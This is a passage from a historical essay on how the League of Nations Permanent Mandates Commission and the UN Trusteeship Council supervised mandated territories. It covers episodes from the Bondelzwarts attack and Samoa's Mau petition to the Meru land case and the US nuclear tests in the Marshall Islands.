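| After the session | The observations go to Belgium, which may comment on them, and to the Council, which forwards them to the Assembly |

The League then published the minutes, the observations and any comments from the mandatory. Most meetings were private, but anyone could later read what the members had asked and how the government had replied. By 1939 the minutes filled about 8,000 pages.

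The Commission examined eleven territories in three weeks that summer and questioned Forthomme at a single meeting. It thanked Belgium for a clear report and asked it to supply more official documents and an outline map the following year, and Forthomme agreed.

The Commission also had a more substantial success in Ruanda. In 1922 it told the Council that the border with Tanganyika harmed the local population. Britain and Belgium negotiated, Britain gave up the Kissaka district, and the Council recorded the agreement in August 1923. But the change depended on both governments' consent, and Belgium gained territory from it. Pierre Orts, the Commission's Belgian member, had himself negotiated the original border with Lord Milner in 1919.

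The Council normally endorsed the Commission's observations and asked the mandatory to act on them. The League of Nations history lists several results, including increased spending on public health in Tanganyika after the Commission raised the subject and France's repeal of a decree that threatened equal trade in its African mandates. P. M. Anker, who wrote the history, worked in the League's own Mandates Section, and his examples do not show what governments would have done without prompting.

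A mandatory could also decline to act. In 1937 the Commission hoped South Africa would help improve the native reserves in South West Africa. A year later it learned that South Africa had decided to stop spending general revenue on them, so that Africans would learn to rely on their own efforts. The Commission replied that the Africans were too poor to provide their own water and medical care. It repeated the point in 1939 and asked whether there was a plan. South Africa had answered every question, so it had broken no rule of procedure.

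### Who sat on the Commission

The Council appointed members for their personal merits. Most had to be nationals of states without mandates. None could hold a post that made them directly dependent on their government, which excluded serving colonial officials but not retired governors.

In 1923 the Commission's nine members came from four mandatory states (Britain, France, Belgium and Japan) and from Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. Of these last five, only Sweden had no colonies. Like Lugard, Jean-Baptiste Beau and Alfredo Freire d'Andrade were former governors, Beau of French Indochina and Freire d'Andrade of Mozambique. Anna Bugge-Wicksell of Sweden was the only woman. The International Labour Organisation sent an expert for labour questions, but nobody from a mandated territory ever had a seat.

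Former governors knew which questions to ask and could recognize an evasive answer, but they also tended to share the assumptions of the officials they questioned. The historian Susan Pedersen, whose book *The Guardians* (2015) is a history of the Commission, gives Western Samoa as an example in the Toynbee Prize Foundation interview *Guarding Empire, Mandating Statehood* (2015). Samoa had high literacy, a representative structure and a working economy. Yet when Samoans organized against New Zealand's rule, most members saw them as simple people led astray by agitators. Only Leopoldo Palacios, the Spanish member, thought the movement resembled nationalism in the Baltic states or the Balkans. Pedersen attributes the others' view to race.

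Members and witnesses sometimes changed places. William Ormsby-Gore, the first British member, resigned to become under-secretary for the colonies and returned in 1923 to answer questions about Tanganyika and the British Cameroons and Togoland. His former colleagues welcomed him warmly. His case suggests how small the circle of members and witnesses was. It is not evidence of bad faith, since Pedersen considers him unusually open to African self-government.

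### What the Commission lacked

No rule expressly prohibited the Commission from visiting a territory, but it believed it needed the Council's authority to investigate on the spot. In 1925 its Spanish member proposed a visit to Palestine. The British member, Lugard, called the idea "quite impracticable" because the mandatory would look like a defendant before a court. William Rappard, by then the Swiss member, said that his own visit to Palestine had entirely changed his point of view, but he opposed a formal proposal because he expected it to cause an explosion of feeling. The Commission never asked for a general right to inspect.

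The Council sent special commissions to mandated territories, mostly to deal with borders and other disputes, and it seldom consulted the Mandates Commission about them. When the Council asked in 1932 for an opinion on a proposed border between Syria and Iraq, the Mandates Commission's members answered that they had only the boundary commission's report to rely on.

The Commission also had little independent evidence. The Secretariat collected newspaper articles, parliamentary debates and scientific studies for it, but Rappard, then director of the Mandates Section, told the members that these documents could never be the sole basis for action. Even the inhabitants' petitions arrived with the mandatory's comments attached.

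The Commission also had no sanctions, so it could not fine a mandatory, compensate victims or remove an official. The Council made the decisions and generally had to be unanimous. A mandatory without a Council seat received one when the Council discussed its territory, so an accused government could, in principle, block a decision against itself.

### The attack on the Bondelzwarts, 1922

The first serious test of the system was South Africa's attack on the Bondelzwarts, which killed more than 115 people. The dog tax that led to the attack was partly a labour policy. Families that hunted with dogs could live without wages, but to pay the tax they had to work for white farmers. Financial Mail's *Bondelswarts* (2022) reports that the administrator, Gysbert Hofmeyr, wanted them to earn a living by "honest labour" instead of hunting.

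On 16 April 1922 Abraham Morris, a leader of the earlier rising against the Germans, returned from exile in South Africa with 18 men and 16 rifles. The police tried to arrest him, and the Bondelzwarts refused to give him up. *The Bondelswarts Rebellion of 1922*, a Rhodes University thesis, calls the attempted arrest and the bungled negotiations that followed the last straw. Their leader, Jacobus Christian, wrote in a letter of 16 May that he had gathered his people because a police sergeant had promised that they would be exterminated within days. Hofmeyr wanted a "decisive blow". According to the Daily Maverick, airmen dropped 16 bombs, and even the settlers' *Windhoek Advertiser* criticized the campaign.

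The League first received an account of the attack from South Africa, whose government had carried it out. In September 1922 the South African delegate presented Hofmeyr's report to the Assembly, where Dantès Bellegarde of Haiti condemned the killings. The Assembly welcomed a South African promise of a full and impartial inquiry. All three men who conducted it belonged to South Africa's Native Affairs Commission, and they split two to one. A cable in the Dominion (1923) summarized their report the following April. According to this summary, the Bondelzwarts had mistakenly believed the administration meant to destroy them, and they should have been warned and called on to surrender before the bombing.

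The Mandates Commission took up the case in July 1923, fourteen months after the attack. It heard Major Herbst, an official from the territory, at three meetings, but none of the Bondelzwarts. Gordon's *Performing South‑west African Expertise in Geneva* describes how South Africans based their claim to expertise on 250 years of "contact" with Africans. Herbst similarly appealed to his thirty years in government service. He argued that no self-respecting administrator could stay in office after a censure from Geneva, and that the Commission was there to collaborate, not to criticize. He added that there was no urgency because the event had "passed and become history". His appeal to experience was weak because, by his own account, the South Africans who had criticized Hofmeyr were also fully competent.

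The Commission criticized Hofmeyr anyway, though its members did not agree on everything. It found the repression excessively severe and thought that a show of force beforehand might have brought a surrender without bloodshed. Its chairman, Alberto Theodoli of Italy, added that the interests of the natives came before those of the whites. The Council passed on the criticism and hoped for better conditions. Contrary to Herbst's prediction, Hofmeyr remained administrator until 1926, which shows that the censure did him little harm.

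### The bombardment of Damascus, 1925

A revolt against French rule began among the Druze of southern Syria in July 1925. When rebels entered Damascus on 18 October, French forces under the high commissioner, General Maurice Sarrail, shelled and bombed the city for about two days. Local estimates put the dead at about 1,400, while French officials gave a much lower figure.

The Commission was meeting in Geneva that month, but the French report before it covered 1924 and could not explain the revolt. Members learned of the bombardment from newspapers and petitions. They postponed their examination to a special session, their eighth, which opened in Rome in February 1926.

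In *A World Made Safe for Empire*, a critical review of Pedersen's book, Greenberg writes that Sarrail was enraged to hear from the Commission that he had no right to massacre rebels. But Paris had already recalled him at the end of October, months before the Commission reached its conclusions. The press and French politics were mostly responsible for his removal. A civilian, Henry de Jouvenel, replaced him.

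In Rome the Commission criticized France's reporting and inconsistent policy but did not condemn the bombardment itself. In a passage quoted in the League of Nations history, it also described its general role. It wrote that if it only had to supervise, it would naturally propose a visit or an inquiry in every difficult case, and if it only had to help the mandatory, it would offer "lavish encouragement" and avoid criticism that might reach the population. It had to do both, and during a revolt the two tasks conflicted directly because any criticism of France could encourage the rebels. The Commission put France's authority first. In May 1926, two months after the session closed, French forces shelled the Midan quarter of Damascus.

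### Famine and forced labour in Ruanda

Drought in Ruanda in the late 1920s led to a famine in 1928 and 1929. Estimates of the deaths often range from 35,000 to 40,000, and many more people fled, some to British Uganda. Belgian demands for labour worsened the shortage by taking people away from their fields. The mandate allowed forced labour only for essential public works and services, and only for adequate pay.

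British missionaries and the arrival of refugees in Uganda helped make the famine known abroad. The Commission could do little except question Belgium. According to Greenberg, the Belgians argued that compulsory work taught the discipline needed for self-rule, but they eventually provided some food relief to meet the Commission's demands. This relief is the clearest benefit to inhabitants in any of the three episodes, though it came after many had died.

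Belgium then required people to plant drought-resistant crops, such as manioc, and to build roads for carrying food. In 1933 the Commission congratulated Belgium on its measures against famine. The extra food and better roads probably saved lives. But forced labour had worsened the famine, and the measures included more of it. The Commission had no inspectors who could ask the workers about it.

In its annual report for 1938, which the League of Nations history reproduces in part, Belgium called famine "an evil memory" and claimed that formerly undernourished people now ate two good meals a day. As evidence of better hygiene, it reported that yearly soap consumption had risen from 14 to 270 tons in ten years. The Commission was grateful for a statement that let it "gauge the development" of the territory. The soap figures may well be accurate, but Belgium chose what to measure, and they do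 not show how many days people were forced to work.

### Publicity, restraint or cover

In *The Guardians*, Pedersen argues that the system's main effect was on international politics, not the welfare of the inhabitants. She says in the Toynbee Prize Foundation interview that mandates "were not governed as a rule differently or better than colonies". But the governments running them had to defend their conduct publicly before an international body, in terms of the inhabitants' welfare. Nationalists, humanitarian groups and rival states could then use the same terms to criticize them. Germany did so after it joined the League in 1926, partly because it resented the loss of its colonies.

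This effect was strongest in Iraq. Greenberg recounts that Britain wanted to end the mandate partly to escape the Commission's oversight. To win the League's approval, it accepted the minority guarantees that later failed and agreed to share Iraq's oilfields with Germany and Italy. International pressure did influence Britain, but much of the benefit went to other European powers.

Greenberg asks whether the proceedings in Geneva mattered much to anyone outside them. He writes that colonial officials largely went on taking resources, raping women and burning villages while diplomats learned to present oppression as part of a civilizing mission. The Commission could not compel the officials to stop, but its approval gave them legitimacy among other Europeans. The Soviet Union called the mandates a fig leaf for imperialism.

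The three episodes support much of this criticism. Nobody from the territories could question a witness, and the Commission's praise was useful to Belgium. But the system also exposed governments to public criticism, which officials disliked even when it did not make them change their policy. If governments had valued the system only for the approval it gave, Herbst would have had less reason to plead for silence in 1923, and Britain less reason to want to escape oversight in Iraq.

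The historian Michael Callahan gives the League more credit, arguing in *Mandates and Empire* (1999) and *A Sacred Trust* (2004) that international accountability made British and French rule in the African mandates more restrained. His case is strongest where a government wanted to change a territory's legal position. In the late 1920s British politicians and Kenyan settlers promoted a closer union of Kenya, Uganda and Tanganyika. Because Tanganyika was a mandate, opponents in Germany and Geneva had grounds to object, and Britain dropped the plan in 1931. Africans and Indians in the region also opposed it, so the League was not solely responsible. Pedersen praises Callahan's two books but notes that they cover only the Class B mandates in Africa. They therefore leave out South West Africa and Syria, where the Commission's criticism had little effect on the use of force.

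The two historians partly measure different things. A government could drop an unpopular plan for a territory because of the League and still treat the people there no better than its colonial subjects. Pedersen also says that press coverage fell because the full Assembly stopped discussing the Commission's reports after 1934, once Germany had left the League.

### Comparing mandates with colonies

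One way to measure the effect of supervision is to compare a mandate with a neighboring colony. Tanganyika, a mandate, and Kenya, a colony, are an obvious pair because Britain governed both. In 1931 Kenya had about 17,000 European residents, roughly twice as many as Tanganyika, although Tanganyika had the larger African population. Kenya's settlers also elected members of its legislature, while Tanganyika's legislature had no elected members. These differences are consistent with the mandate having protected Africans from settler power.

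The figures are also consistent with other explanations. Kenya had highlands that attracted Europeans, and its government had encouraged them to settle there before 1914. In Tanganyika, Britain had expelled most German settlers after the war. The two territories therefore entered the 1920s with different land systems and settler populations, and the figures cannot separate the League's influence from these differences.

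The American political scientist Ralph Bunche, who later won the Nobel Peace Prize, made a closer comparison in his 1934 Harvard dissertation. He travelled to West Africa and compared French Togoland, a mandate, with the neighbouring French colony of Dahomey. France ruled both, so differences between colonial powers could not affect the comparison. Bunche found little difference in how France governed them day to day. His result counts against the claim that a mandate reliably produced better government, but with only one territory of each kind he could not rule out other local causes. The comparison is also weak evidence about British, Belgian or South African rule.

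Pedersen decided against a comparative method for *The Guardians* because, as she told the Toynbee Prize Foundation, the territories differ too much and there are "too many variables". Her earlier research suggests that colonies are also a poor baseline for judging mandates, because League publicity could change policy in colonies too. When the League took up child slavery in Hong Kong, a British colony, Britain introduced legislation partly to fend off League interference. The similarity Bunche found between Togoland and Dahomey could therefore mean that supervision did nothing for Togoland, or that some of its effects also reached Dahomey.

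## Petitions and visiting missions: how inhabitants were heard

The petition, a complaint or request to the supervisory body, was the only official way for inhabitants of a mandate to contradict the mandatory's account of its rule. A supervisory body can give petitioners a hearing, a right to a reasoned reply, or a say in the decision, which makes the outcome depend partly on their consent. The League gave petitioners a limited hearing. The United Nations gave them a much better one and a formal reply, but inhabitants had no vote under either system on the bodies that judged their petitions.

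### The League's rules

Under rules the League Council adopted in January 1923, inhabitants had to send their petitions through the mandatory, which could attach comments. Petitioners living elsewhere wrote to the chairman of the Permanent Mandates Commission, who set aside what he considered trivial and sent the rest to the mandatory for comment. In both cases the accused government saw the complaint and could reply to it, but the petitioner had no right to answer the reply.

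According to the League of Nations history, the Commission would not consider petitions that were anonymous, repeated a recent one, raised disputes that belonged in the courts, or made complaints incompatible with the Covenant or the mandate. The last ground excluded some of the most important grievances. JTA reports that the Commission refused to consider telegrams from Arab communities in Chile and Paris against the Balfour Declaration because they attacked the terms of the Palestine mandate. The rule was consistent with the Commission's role, since it had no power to change those terms, but inhabitants could not take such a complaint to any other League body.

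The rules also relied on governments to forward complaints about themselves. In June 1927 the Commission's chairman, Theodoli, said that some petitions were not reaching Geneva. That December a British minister told parliament that one British territory had since declined to forward a petition, and that London had ordered it to do so (Hansard, 1927). The petition complained about a foreign government, so Britain had little to lose by forwarding it.

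In 1926 the Commission told the Council that it sometimes could not judge a petition without hearing the petitioner. The Council consulted the mandatories, who all objected. They argued that hearings would turn the Commission into a court, weaken their authority and encourage intrigue. The Council agreed with them in March 1927 but left itself free to make an exception. Members of the Commission could still meet petitioners privately.

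### Samoa's mass petition

In Western Samoa, most adult men signed a single petition. The Mau, a movement whose name means a firmly held opinion, opposed the administrator, Major-General George Richardson, and wanted Samoans to run their own affairs. Its supporters objected to taxes and to the deportation of opponents without trial. Samoans could not sit in the territory's Legislative Council or vote for its members. When the Commission asked about this in 1924, New Zealand's representative replied that Samoans would be admitted when his government "thought it wise".

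New Zealand deported Olaf Nelson, a wealthy merchant of Swedish and Samoan descent and a leader of the Mau, for five years. In his pamphlet *Samoa at Geneva*, Nelson writes that 7,982 of about 8,500 adult male taxpayers, or about 94 percent, signed the petition. He was not a neutral source, and some men may have signed because their chiefs did, but even a much lower figure would have shown broad opposition. The League received the petition from New Zealand on 25 May 1928, according to the Evening Post, less than three weeks before the Commission met.

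Nelson travelled to Geneva to represent the signatories. The Commission refused to hear him or let him into the room, but it heard Richardson, whose conduct the signatories had complained about. *Samoa Under the Sailing Gods*, a book by another petitioner, Newton Rowe, recounts that Lugard also tried and failed to persuade his colleagues not to meet Nelson privately.

The Mandates Commission relied heavily on a New Zealand royal commission that had taken evidence from 155 witnesses in Samoa and cleared the administration. This inquiry was more thorough than any the Mandates Commission could have made from Geneva, but New Zealand, the accused government, had appointed the investigators. The Mandates Commission concluded that the petitioners had substantiated none of their important charges. It condemned Nelson for working on "the minds of an impressionable people" and regretted that Richardson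 had lacked the means to enforce the law. It hoped that New Zealand would restore peace by a policy "both firm and liberal".

This explanation made the signatures easy to discount, since the more Samoans signed, the more people Nelson had supposedly misled. Nelson also points out that the Commission used the same wording to reject several petitions, including one from the Anti-Slavery and Aborigines' Protection Society in London. The administration invited Samoan leaders to hear the findings on 18 August, so the government could present the verdict before Nelson, the petitioners' representative, received the official text on 22 September.

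In November 1929 the Commission's chairman recalled its hope that New Zealand would have regained "complete control of the situation". On 28 December police tried to arrest the Mau's secretary during a procession in Apia, the capital, and the marchers resisted. NZHistory's *Black Saturday*, a New Zealand government account, records that police gunfire killed eight Samoans, including the Mau leader Tupua Tamasese Lealofi III, who was trying to restrain the crowd. Samoans beat a constable to death. The coroner, a New Zealander, found the police rifle fire understandable but unnecessary.

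Two weeks later the administrator declared the Mau seditious. As many as 1,500 of its men fled into the bush, and 200 marines, seamen and military police hunted them with help from a seaplane. In April 1930 a member of the British parliament asked about a special inquiry. According to Hansard, the foreign secretary answered that the Commission could "safely be trusted" to suggest any action needed. The Otago Daily Times' *Samoa* (1930) reports that Theodoli ended that year's examination by congratulating New Zealand on its efforts for the Samoans' welfare.

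By rejecting the Samoans' complaint and then pressing New Zealand to regain control, the Commission had given the administration more reason to use force than to negotiate. But it did not cause the shooting, which began with a bungled arrest.

Hassall (2016), in *New Zealand, the League of Nations, and the Mandate over Western Samoa*, takes a more favourable view of the Commission. He finds that its questions about schools, land and labour made New Zealand more diligent, and that petitions gave people outside government a platform. His evidence mostly predates the mass petition. The Commission could examine the details of an administration well and still respond badly when most of the population rejected that administration. New Zealand changed its policy only after the Labour Party won the 1935 election. The new government recognized the Mau and let Nelson return.

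### What the United Nations changed

States that administered trust territories held half the seats on the Trusteeship Council, and other states held the rest. The members were governments, not independent experts. Each had one vote, and a simple majority decided. Because a tied motion failed, the administering states could block a resolution by all voting together, but they could not outvote the others.

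The UN Trusteeship Council's *Rules of Procedure for the Trusteeship Council* (1947) contain 18 rules on petitions and six on visits. The UN Trusteeship Council had debated whether to hear people in person, how petitions should reach it and whether anyone should screen them first. It allowed oral petitions and let inhabitants write directly to the United Nations, though it still generally refused disputes that belonged in the courts. A typical petition in the 1950s went through these steps:

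1. The petitioner wrote to the Secretary-General or handed the petition to a visiting mission.
2. The UN staff circulated it to Council members, including the administering authority, which sent written observations.
3. A standing committee of six, half of them from administering states, questioned that authority's representative and drafted a resolution. The Council could also hear the petitioner.
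4. The Council debated the draft and voted on it.
5. The Secretary-General sent the result to the petitioner.

Petitioners received an answer under this procedure, but often not a useful one. Many resolutions merely drew the petitioner's attention to the administering authority's observations. Someone who had complained to the UN about a district officer might receive a reply based on what that officer had told his superiors. Petitioners with a larger cause could also ask to address the General Assembly's Fourth Committee, which dealt with colonial questions. Every UN member had a vote there, so the administering states were a small minority.

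Visiting missions let the UN check some of these claims in person. They usually had four members, two from administering states and two from others, and went to each region about every three years. They held public meetings and collected petitions, but spent only weeks in a territory and depended on its officials for transport and much of their information.

The Council sent its first mission to Samoa in July 1947, after Samoan leaders had asked in late 1946 for self-government with New Zealand as protector and adviser. New Zealand announced plans for a legislature with a Samoan majority before the mission reported. The mission was not the only cause, since New Zealand's Labour government was already willing to make reforms. But the UN treated the Samoans' request as a political proposal to discuss with them, whereas the League had treated the petition of 1928 as the work of an agitator.

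### The Ewe demand for reunification

In 1947 the All-Ewe Conference, formed the year before, petitioned the UN to bring the divided Ewe people under one administration. That December their spokesman, Sylvanus Olympio, put the case to the Trusteeship Council in person, the first petitioner from an African trust territory to do so.

Britain and France accepted that the border between their territories caused hardship but did not agree that it should be removed. They eased some restrictions on crossing it and set up joint consultative bodies, which had no power over the border. The petitioners also disagreed among themselves. The All-Ewe Conference wanted to unite the Ewe, including those in the Gold Coast, while others wanted to unite the two Togolands, many of whose northern inhabitants were not Ewe. Both governments could cite this disagreement as a reason to do little, though it was also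 a real obstacle.

A mission visited both Togolands in 1955. The United Nations records that the Council held a special session that November to consider the mission's separate report on unification and the future of the British territory. After a plebiscite in 1956, British Togoland became part of Ghana, and the Ewe remained divided.

The petition had failed, but the UN's involvement later helped Olympio win office. After the General Assembly rejected the 1956 referendum in French Togoland, France agreed to an election there under UN supervision. Olympio's party won it in April 1958. French authorities had barred him from standing, but he became prime minister and led Togo to independence in 1960. He then resisted a union with Ghana, which would have reunited the Ewe under Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah.

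### The Meru land case

In November 1951 the British administration in Tanganyika began to evict about 3,000 Meru people from land near Mount Meru to make room for European ranches. Police and labourers destroyed their houses. The government argued that the ranches would increase production. It offered the Meru other land and compensation, which they refused.

The Meru raised money to send Kirilo Japhet, one of their leaders, to New York. He and their lawyer, Earle Seaton, put the case to the UN in 1952. In July the Trusteeship Council expressed regret at the evictions but did not tell Britain to return the land. Kirilo then spoke to the Fourth Committee, where a majority supported a stronger resolution. In December the resolution won more votes for than against in the full Assembly, but not the two-thirds majority it needed.

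The Meru had an unusually strong case, with a specific grievance, a lawyer, a witness and more supporters than opponents in the Assembly. Britain still kept the land for the ranches, because even a two-thirds vote would not have compelled it to return the land. The eviction had also taken place months before the first hearing, and the Charter gave the Council no power to suspend a government's action while it considered a petition. The petitioners were therefore asking the Council to reverse an eviction, which is usually harder than preventing one.

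Kirilo returned to Tanganyika and spoke about the case around the country, which gave a local land dispute a national audience and showed other Africans how to use the UN. Ullrich Lohrmann's history *Voices from Tanganyika* (2007) describes the territory's decolonization as a three-way relationship between its people, Britain and the UN. From this perspective, the Meru petition mattered for what later nationalists learned from it as well as for its result.

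### A timetable for Tanganyika

The Tanganyika African National Union (TANU), the nationalist party led by the schoolteacher Julius Nyerere, was weeks old when a UN mission arrived in August 1954. The mission's members came from New Zealand, the United States, India and El Salvador. Three of them proposed a timetable under which Tanganyika would govern itself within 20 to 25 years, and perhaps much sooner. The New Zealand chairman dissented.

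Britain rejected a fixed date, arguing that it would unsettle the smaller communities and move faster than the territory's economic and political development. It was planning a legislature with equal numbers of African, Asian and European representatives, although the territory had about eight million Africans and fewer than 25,000 Europeans. The American government distanced itself from the mission's American member, and the Trusteeship Council did not endorse the timetable.

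In March 1955 Nyerere addressed the Council in New York. He supported the mission's report and asked Britain to declare that Tanganyika would become a primarily African state. When he came home, the Catholic school where he taught made him choose between his job and politics, and he resigned.

Tanganyika became independent in December 1961, less than seven years after the mission had scandalized officials by suggesting a 25-year timetable. Neighbouring Uganda and Kenya, which had no visiting missions, followed in 1962 and 1963. Tanganyika's lead of one or two years is consistent with some UN influence, but TANU's overwhelming support and the small number of settlers may explain it just as well. The mission's clearest effect was to make a date for self-government a respectable demand. Nyerere could point out that three of the UN's own inspectors had proposed one.

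### Petitions from French Cameroon

The Union des populations du Cameroun (UPC), founded in 1948, wanted independence for French Cameroon and its reunification with the British Cameroons. Its leader, Ruben Um Nyobé, addressed the Fourth Committee in 1952 and returned in the next two years. The party used his speeches to recruit at home, and its local branches and women's organization encouraged members to write to the UN themselves.

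In May 1955 riots and police gunfire killed at least 25 people, and on 13 July France banned the UPC. A UN mission visited between October and December. Tens of thousands of petitions and other messages reached the UN from the territory in 1955 and 1956. Many were about arrests, beatings and burned houses, as well as independence. The historian Meredith Terretta finds that the petitioners saw human rights and national independence as parts of the same claim. They appealed to the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and groups abroad helped publicize their cases.

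The Council received too many petitions to investigate each one, so it grouped many together as raising general questions that it would consider with the annual report. This was practical, since many petitions repeated the same political demands, but a villager's account of a particular arrest could be overlooked in a general debate about Cameroon's future. The mission largely accepted the French view that the UPC had caused the violence.

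The UPC took up arms in late 1956, and French-led troops killed Um Nyobé in September 1958. In early 1959, UPC exiles asked the General Assembly to require new elections before independence, but the Assembly agreed to end the trusteeship without new elections. Terretta's 2012 article takes its title from the words "We had been fooled into thinking that the UN watches over the entire world".

### What petitioners gained and risked

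Few of the petitioners in these cases got what they asked for, but governments had to explain themselves in public, and petitioners learned how to build alliances abroad. A trip to New York could also turn a local leader into a national one. Nyerere and Olympio both went on to lead their countries. This benefit depended on having an organization at home that could use the publicity. An isolated villager who wrote to the UN about a lost field had no party to continue the campaign after the Council replied.

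Petitioners could also be heard but left unprotected. When Marshall Islanders petitioned against American nuclear tests in 1954, the United States had a seat on the Trusteeship Council. South Africa refused UN supervision of South West Africa, and in 1956 the International Court had to advise whether a UN committee could hear petitioners from the territory.

Petitioners took a further risk because the UN sent their complaints to the administering authority for its observations. The authority needed the details to reply, and an anonymous accusation would have been hard to check. But the police could also learn from a signed petition who had complained and where to find them. After July 1955, anyone in French Cameroon who signed as a UPC member was admitting to belonging to an illegal organization. France had still not lifted the ban when Cameroon became independent on 1 January 1960.

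## The security exception: nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands

The Marshall Islanders who petitioned the United Nations in 1954 had a weaker legal position than petitioners from Tanganyika or Togoland. Their atolls belonged to the Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands, the only strategic area under the trusteeship system. The United States governed the territory and could close any part of it to UN inspection. Between 1946 and 1958 it exploded 67 nuclear weapons at or near two of those atolls, Bikini and Enewetak.

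### A trusteeship on American terms

Article 82 of the UN Charter allowed a trusteeship agreement to designate all or part of a territory as a strategic area. Under Article 83, the Security Council, rather than the General Assembly, exercised all the UN's functions there. The aims of trusteeship still applied to the people living there. The Security Council was to use the Trusteeship Council's help on political, economic, social and educational matters, but only as far as the agreement and security allowed.

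The strategic area was a compromise within the American government. Some officials wanted to annex the islands, which American forces had captured from Japan, and others wanted an ordinary trusteeship. President Harry Truman chose a trusteeship that permitted military use. The United States drafted the agreement, and the Security Council unanimously approved it, with few changes, in Resolution 21 on 2 April 1947. There is no known evidence that anyone consulted the islanders.

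The terms, in the UN Security Council's *Trusteeship Agreement for the Former Japanese Mandated Islands* (1947), gave the United States both duties and exemptions:

- Article 5 entitled it to build bases and station forces, which Japan's mandate had prohibited.
- Article 6 required it to protect the inhabitants' health and to protect them "against the loss of their lands and resources".
- Article 13 let it decide how far UN reports, petitions and visits would apply to any area it closed "for security reasons".
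- Article 15 ruled out any change to the agreement, or an end to it, without American consent.

As a permanent member of the Security Council, the United States could also veto decisions by the body that supervised its trusteeship. According to the United Nations' *Article 83*, a study of how the UN applied that article, the US representative said he would not veto two amendments he opposed, because he thought it improper when his government was also a party to the agreement. But he added that the United States could withdraw the draft agreement if the amendments passed. One would have removed a clause that let the United States favour its own businesses over those of other UN members. The other would have let the Security Council change or end the agreement on its own. The Council rejected both. American forces already occupied the islands, so the threat to withdraw the draft was probably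 as effective as a veto.

Changes to other trusteeship agreements also needed the administering authority's consent. The bigger difference was the General Assembly's exclusion, which meant the islanders could not take a case there the way the Meru of Tanganyika later did over their land.

In March 1949 the Security Council asked the Trusteeship Council to examine reports and petitions from the islands on its behalf. By the end of its session in mid-1954 the Trusteeship Council had considered 28 petitions and sent two visiting missions. According to the United Nations study, the Trusteeship Council's reports went to the Security Council's members for information, but the Security Council did not consider them. The United States closed Bikini and Enewetak to visiting missions and notified the Security Council, which did not consider the closures either, and the United States did not need its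 veto because nobody forced a vote.

### Sixty-seven tests

On 24 January 1946 the United States named Bikini as its "final choice" for a test site. It then asked the people of Bikini to leave temporarily for "the good of mankind and to end all world wars", according to *Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment* (2024), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR). In March, 167 people moved to Rongerik Atoll. The table groups the tests by series. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

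| Test series | Year | At or near Enewetak | At Bikini | Combined yield in megatons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroads | 1946 | 0 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Sandstone | 1948 | 3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Greenhouse | 1951 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Ivy | 1952 | 2 | 0 | 10.9 |
| Castle | 1954 | 1 | 5 | 48.2 |
| Redwing | 1956 | 11 | 6 | 20.8 |
| Hardtack I | 1958 | 23 | 10 | 28.0 |
| **All tests** | | **44** | **23** | **about 108.5** |

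The 67 tests had a total yield more than 7,200 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The two Crossroads tests took place in July 1946, when the United States still held the islands as a military occupier. The other 65 took place under UN trusteeship, when it had a treaty duty to protect the inhabitants' land and health. The UN Human Rights Council's *Technical assistance and capacity-building to address the human rights implications* (2022), a resolution on the tests, wrongly places all 67 under trusteeship.

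For the people of Bikini, the temporary move became permanent. They reportedly went hungry on Rongerik, and in 1948 the United States moved them to Kwajalein and then to Kili, an island less than half the size of Bikini, with no lagoon for fishing. In 1968 it announced that Bikini was habitable again, and some of them went back. Measurements then found rising levels of radioactive caesium in their bodies, and in 1978 they had to leave again. According to the Marshall Islands government, the United States first told the people of Enewetak that they would be away for three to five years. They returned in 1980, but those from Enjebi, one of Enewetak's islands, are still displaced.

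### Bravo, 1 March 1954

Bravo, the first test of the Castle series, was the largest the United States ever carried out. Its designers expected about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, mainly because a form of lithium they had thought nearly inert added to the reaction. Fallout drifted east over inhabited atolls, including Rongelap, some 160 kilometres away, and Utirik, further on. Children on Rongelap reportedly played in the white ash, which looked like snow. People there soon suffered vomiting and skin burns.

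American servicemen at a weather station on Rongerik left the next day. The United States evacuated Rongelap on 3 March and Utirik on 4 March. It never evacuated the roughly 400 people of Ailuk, although it knew they would receive more than the permitted dose. According to American records cited by OHCHR, "the effort required" seemed too great compared with the possible health risks.

The United States has described the exposure as an accident, caused by the unexpected yield and a sudden change in the wind. Its own documents support only part of this. A 2013 history from the US military's Defense Threat Reduction Agency concludes that the yield "was not a total surprise" and that the wind shift contributed little to the fallout on Rongelap and Utirik. Another American account shows that officials knew before the test that the winds were changing. This is good evidence of carelessness, but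 it does not show that anyone meant to irradiate the islanders.

Some Marshallese officials believe the exposure was deliberate, largely because of the medical research that followed. Within days, American doctors began studying the exposed islanders under Project 4.1. A later report, written partly by a member of the Marshall Islands' National Nuclear Commission, describes painful procedures, including the extraction of teeth and bone marrow. In 1995 an American presidential committee on radiation experiments found that doctors appeared to have neither sought nor obtained the islanders' consent for tests and treatment. The committee recommended an apology, but it found no evidence that research was the motive for exposing the islanders.

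The return to Rongelap is harder to defend. In 1957 the United States declared the atoll "perfectly safe for human habitation" and sent its people home. It also noted that their return would provide "most valuable ecological radiation data on human beings". In 1956 Merril Eisenbud, a health and safety official at the US Atomic Energy Commission, had reportedly said that "these people are more like us than mice". Officials may have believed that Rongelap was safe, but the government that made this judgement also wanted data from the people living there, and no independent body checked it.

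In 1985 the Rongelapese decided to leave because they no longer trusted American assurances. A ship from the environmental group Greenpeace carried more than 300 of them to an island in Kwajalein Atoll.

### The health record

The evidence of harm is strongest for Rongelap, where thyroid cancer and other thyroid diseases became more common after Bravo. It is less certain for the country as a whole. In 2010 scientists at the US National Cancer Institute estimated that fallout would eventually cause about 170 extra cancers among some 25,000 Marshallese, or 1.6 percent of all the cancers expected in that group. Marshallese representatives describe a much larger effect. They told the Human Rights Council that the tests had left their people with some of the highest cancer rates in the world (UN Geneva, 2024).

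Estimates like the Cancer Institute's depend on reconstructed radiation doses, and the United States collected most of the data. Limited treatment also contributes to high cancer mortality. The Marshall Islands has no oncologist or radiation therapy, and 58 percent of its cancer patients die within five years of diagnosis.

The tests also damaged health in ways a cancer estimate doesn't measure. Many islanders who feared contaminated fish and crops turned to processed food, which public health bodies associate with the country's high rates of diabetes and obesity. In 1983 the Marshallese activist Darlene Keju reported hundreds of miscarriages, stillbirths and severe birth defects. OHCHR notes that scientists have not yet detected inherited effects of radiation in humans, though they have in other species. Fallout could still have harmed children exposed in the womb, but nobody kept good enough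 records to show how many.
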